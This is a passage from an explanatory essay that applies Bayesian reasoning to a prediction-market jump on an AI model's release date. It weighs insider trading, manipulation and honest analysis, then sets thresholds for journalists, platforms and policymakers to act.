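The later contracts rose too little to fit real news about June. A release by 30 June also counts for every later deadline. If the chance of a June release were 62 percent and the odds of a later launch had not changed, the July contract should have cost about 76 cents and the September one about 86. July rose only enough to stay above June. If it had fallen below June, anyone could have bought Yes on July and No on June for less than a dollar and been certain to get at least a dollar back.

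An insider would still have had good reason to concentrate on the June contract, because a winning share bought at 30 cents returns 233 percent, compared with 82 percent for July and 33 percent for September. The small rise in the later contracts is therefore only weak evidence against insider trading.

The matching Kalshi contract rose from 31 to 36 cents. A Yes share on Kalshi and a No share on Polymarket cost 74 cents together and would pay a dollar if the contracts always settled the same way. But Kalshi requires a release before the listed date, while Polymarket also counts a release on that date. If both list 30 June, a launch that day would leave both shares worthless, so part of the price gap may come from the difference in wording rather than disbelief.

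The later deadlines and Kalshi get a single ratio for each explanation, because both show how much other traders believed the buyers. Outside analysis gets 0.6, since an honest analyst could have used either exchange. Inside information and outcome manipulation get 0.7, since an employee might avoid Kalshi because of its identity checks. Price manipulation gets 1.2.

### After the buying stops

A day later the June contract trades at 58 cents, and the five main buyers have not bought again. Most of the four-cent fall comes from the passing of a day rather than a reversal. In Nechepurenko's model of deadline contracts, a 62-cent contract falls to about 59 cents after one uneventful day if the launch is equally likely on each remaining day.

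Part of a purchase's effect on the price is also usually temporary. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) estimates that a typical surprise in order flow moved a price by 0.15 points permanently and 0.18 points temporarily. At the rate that Rasooly and Rozzi measured in their follow-up experiment on Manifold, an uninformed push of 32 points would lose about 8 points in a day. By that standard the price has held well, so the ratio is 2 for the three kinds of informed buyer. It is 1.2 for a price manipulator, because copiers may be holding the price up. Kalshi's price has risen to 49 cents, but this is not separate evidence, because traders who profit from gaps between the two prices keep them linked.

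The five wallets made 80 percent of the purchases. Four of them opened in the past eight days and hold no other positions. In December 2025, The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described a similar case, in which four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

The new accounts, the single market and the one-sided trading count as one signal, because a new account that has made one bet has necessarily traded one market on one side. This signal gets a ratio of 3 for inside information and for outcome manipulation. It gets 2 for a manipulator, who may want one person's buying to look like many people's, and 1 for an analyst, who is as likely as a mistaken bettor to use a new account.

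Finally, someone may manipulate a price because they would profit if others believed it. Nobody finds a funding round, a share sale or anyone promoting the odds, which halves the probability of manipulation relative to the other explanations. The press seldom quotes technology odds, but the low starting probability already accounts for that, so it isn't a reason to lower the probability further.

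### The running total

| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Outside analysis | Inside information | Price manipulation | Outcome manipulation | Mistaken bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 45% |
| Wording and control | ×0.8 → 21% | ×1 → 21% | ×1 → 9% | ×0.3 → 1% | 48% |
| No earlier public clue | ×0.33 → 9% | ×0.83 → 22% | ×1 → 10% | ×0.83 → 1% | 59% |
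| Hurried buying in a thin market | ×0.7 → 6% | ×0.7 → 16% | ×1.5 → 16% | ×0.7 → under 1% | 61% |
| Other dates and Kalshi barely move | ×0.6 → 4% | ×0.7 → 12% | ×1.2 → 20% | ×0.7 → under 1% | 64% |
| Price holds for a day | ×2 → 7% | ×2 → 19% | ×1.2 → 20% | ×2 → 1% | 53% |
| New accounts with one bet | ×1 → 4% | ×3 → 36% | ×2 → 25% | ×3 → 1% | 33% |
| Nobody found who gains | ×1 → 5% | ×1 → 41% | ×0.5 → 15% | ×1 → 1% | 38% |

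After seven checks, the move is only slightly more likely to have come from an insider than from a mistaken bettor. Counting the new accounts as three independent signals would have raised the probability of inside information to 77 percent and made the diagnosis look nearly settled.

If the search had instead found a strong clue published at 11:20 that morning, the ratios for that check would be 7 for outside analysis (0.70 / 0.10) and 2.5 for inside information and outcome manipulation. With everything else unchanged, the probability of outside analysis would rise from 5 to 35 percent, and that of a mistaken bettor would fall from 38 to 14 percent. The probability of inside information would barely change, at 44 percent, because a real launch tends to leave public clues whether or not someone leaks it.

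### A contract on AI regulation

The same checks work for government decisions, but more people may know the outcome early. Orrery's *The market moved* listed a contract on whether the US government would remove public access to another major AI model in 2026. It stood at 44 cents on about $5,500 of volume. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN on campaign questions whose answers staff and speechwriters already know. Agency staff and lobbyists may likewise know about government decisions in advance.

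If a contract jumps from 44 to 65 cents, for example, the starting probabilities might be 20 percent for outside analysis, 35 for inside information, 10 for price manipulation, 5 for outcome manipulation and 30 for a mistaken bettor. The starting probability of outcome manipulation is higher than in the launch case because an official may both bet on the decision and influence it. The contract's wording also needs care because a company might withdraw a model voluntarily after a private request.

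Finding no public clue only halves the weight on outside analysis (a ratio of 0.5), because policy analysts often rely on general judgement. New accounts get the same ratios as before. Price manipulation gets a ratio of 2 for motive, because a rival company or campaign group could show legislators the price as a sign of momentum. If the other checks are neutral, the result is about 53 percent for inside information, 20 for price manipulation, 15 for a mistaken bettor, 8 for outcome manipulation and 5 for outside analysis.

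A price can rise before a government decision without any wrongdoing. Fan and colleagues found a median price of 76 cents one day before reports of 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures, which officials often negotiate partly in public, compared with 32 cents before military strikes. A lobbyist may also learn of a decision without promising secrecy, and would then not hold inside information in the legal sense.

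### How sure each user needs to be

A forecaster can adjust a probability without deciding who the buyers are. In the invented case, a launch by 30 June has a 60 percent chance if an outside analyst is buying, 80 percent if an insider is, 90 percent if someone is manipulating the outcome, and 30 percent otherwise. Weighted by the probability of each explanation, these average 53 percent, so the forecaster should move most of the way from 30 percent to the current price of 58 cents. The probability of a launch in the coming week is lower. Right after the jump, when the contract stood at 62 cents, the price implied only about a 38 percent chance of launch in the next seven days, assuming the chance was the same each day.

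The other users have to decide whether to act, and how confident they need to be depends on which mistake is worse. If acting wrongly is k times as bad as wrongly holding back, acting makes sense when the probability that it is justified exceeds k / (k + 1).

| Decision (all figures illustrative) | Explanations that would justify it | k | Threshold | Launch case | Regulation case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
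| Journalist leads a story with the jump | Outside analysis, inside information, outcome manipulation | 4 | 80% | 47% | 65% |
| Platform reviews the accounts | Inside information, either kind of manipulation | 1/19 | 5% | 57% | 80% |
| Platform freezes the accounts | Inside information, either kind of manipulation | 9 | 90% | 57% | 80% |
| Policymaker opens an inquiry | Inside information, outcome manipulation | 1 | 50% | 43% | 60% |

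A journalist can still report the price, with less certainty, by describing where it came from. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend giving the exchange, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume and whether trading was unusually one-sided during the move. In *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (October 2026), 24/7 Wall St. told investors that the figure was too high to ignore, but did not give the volume or explain what would count as a pause.

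Platforms can review accounts on weak evidence because a review does little harm to an innocent customer. Scripps News reported that a handful of small winning bets was enough for Kalshi to start looking. Freezing an account is more serious, and screens that flag suspicious traders produce many false positives. Before freezing accounts in the launch case, the platform would need further evidence, such as a device shared with an employee of the lab, that is about seven times as likely if the buyers broke the rules as if they did not. The platform can look for that evidence until the contract pays out. A size limit alone would not help, since Kalshi's standard release contract sets its position accountability level, above which an exchange may ask about a holding, at $25,000 per member.

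Policymakers have more reason to act when the suspected source is a public official. Raw Story's *'Alarm bells' ring in White House* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that White House lawyers questioned aides after five anonymous Polymarket accounts made big bets. Questioning staff is a much smaller step than a criminal investigation, so it can start from weaker evidence.

A series of similar moves can also justify an inquiry when no single move does. If five launches by the same lab each had an independent 41 percent chance of involving an insider, the chance that at least one did would be 93 percent. But the five estimates use the same starting probabilities and guesses about new accounts, so an error in either would affect all five. An inquiry that obtained the lab's access logs for one launch would provide evidence that does not depend on those guesses.
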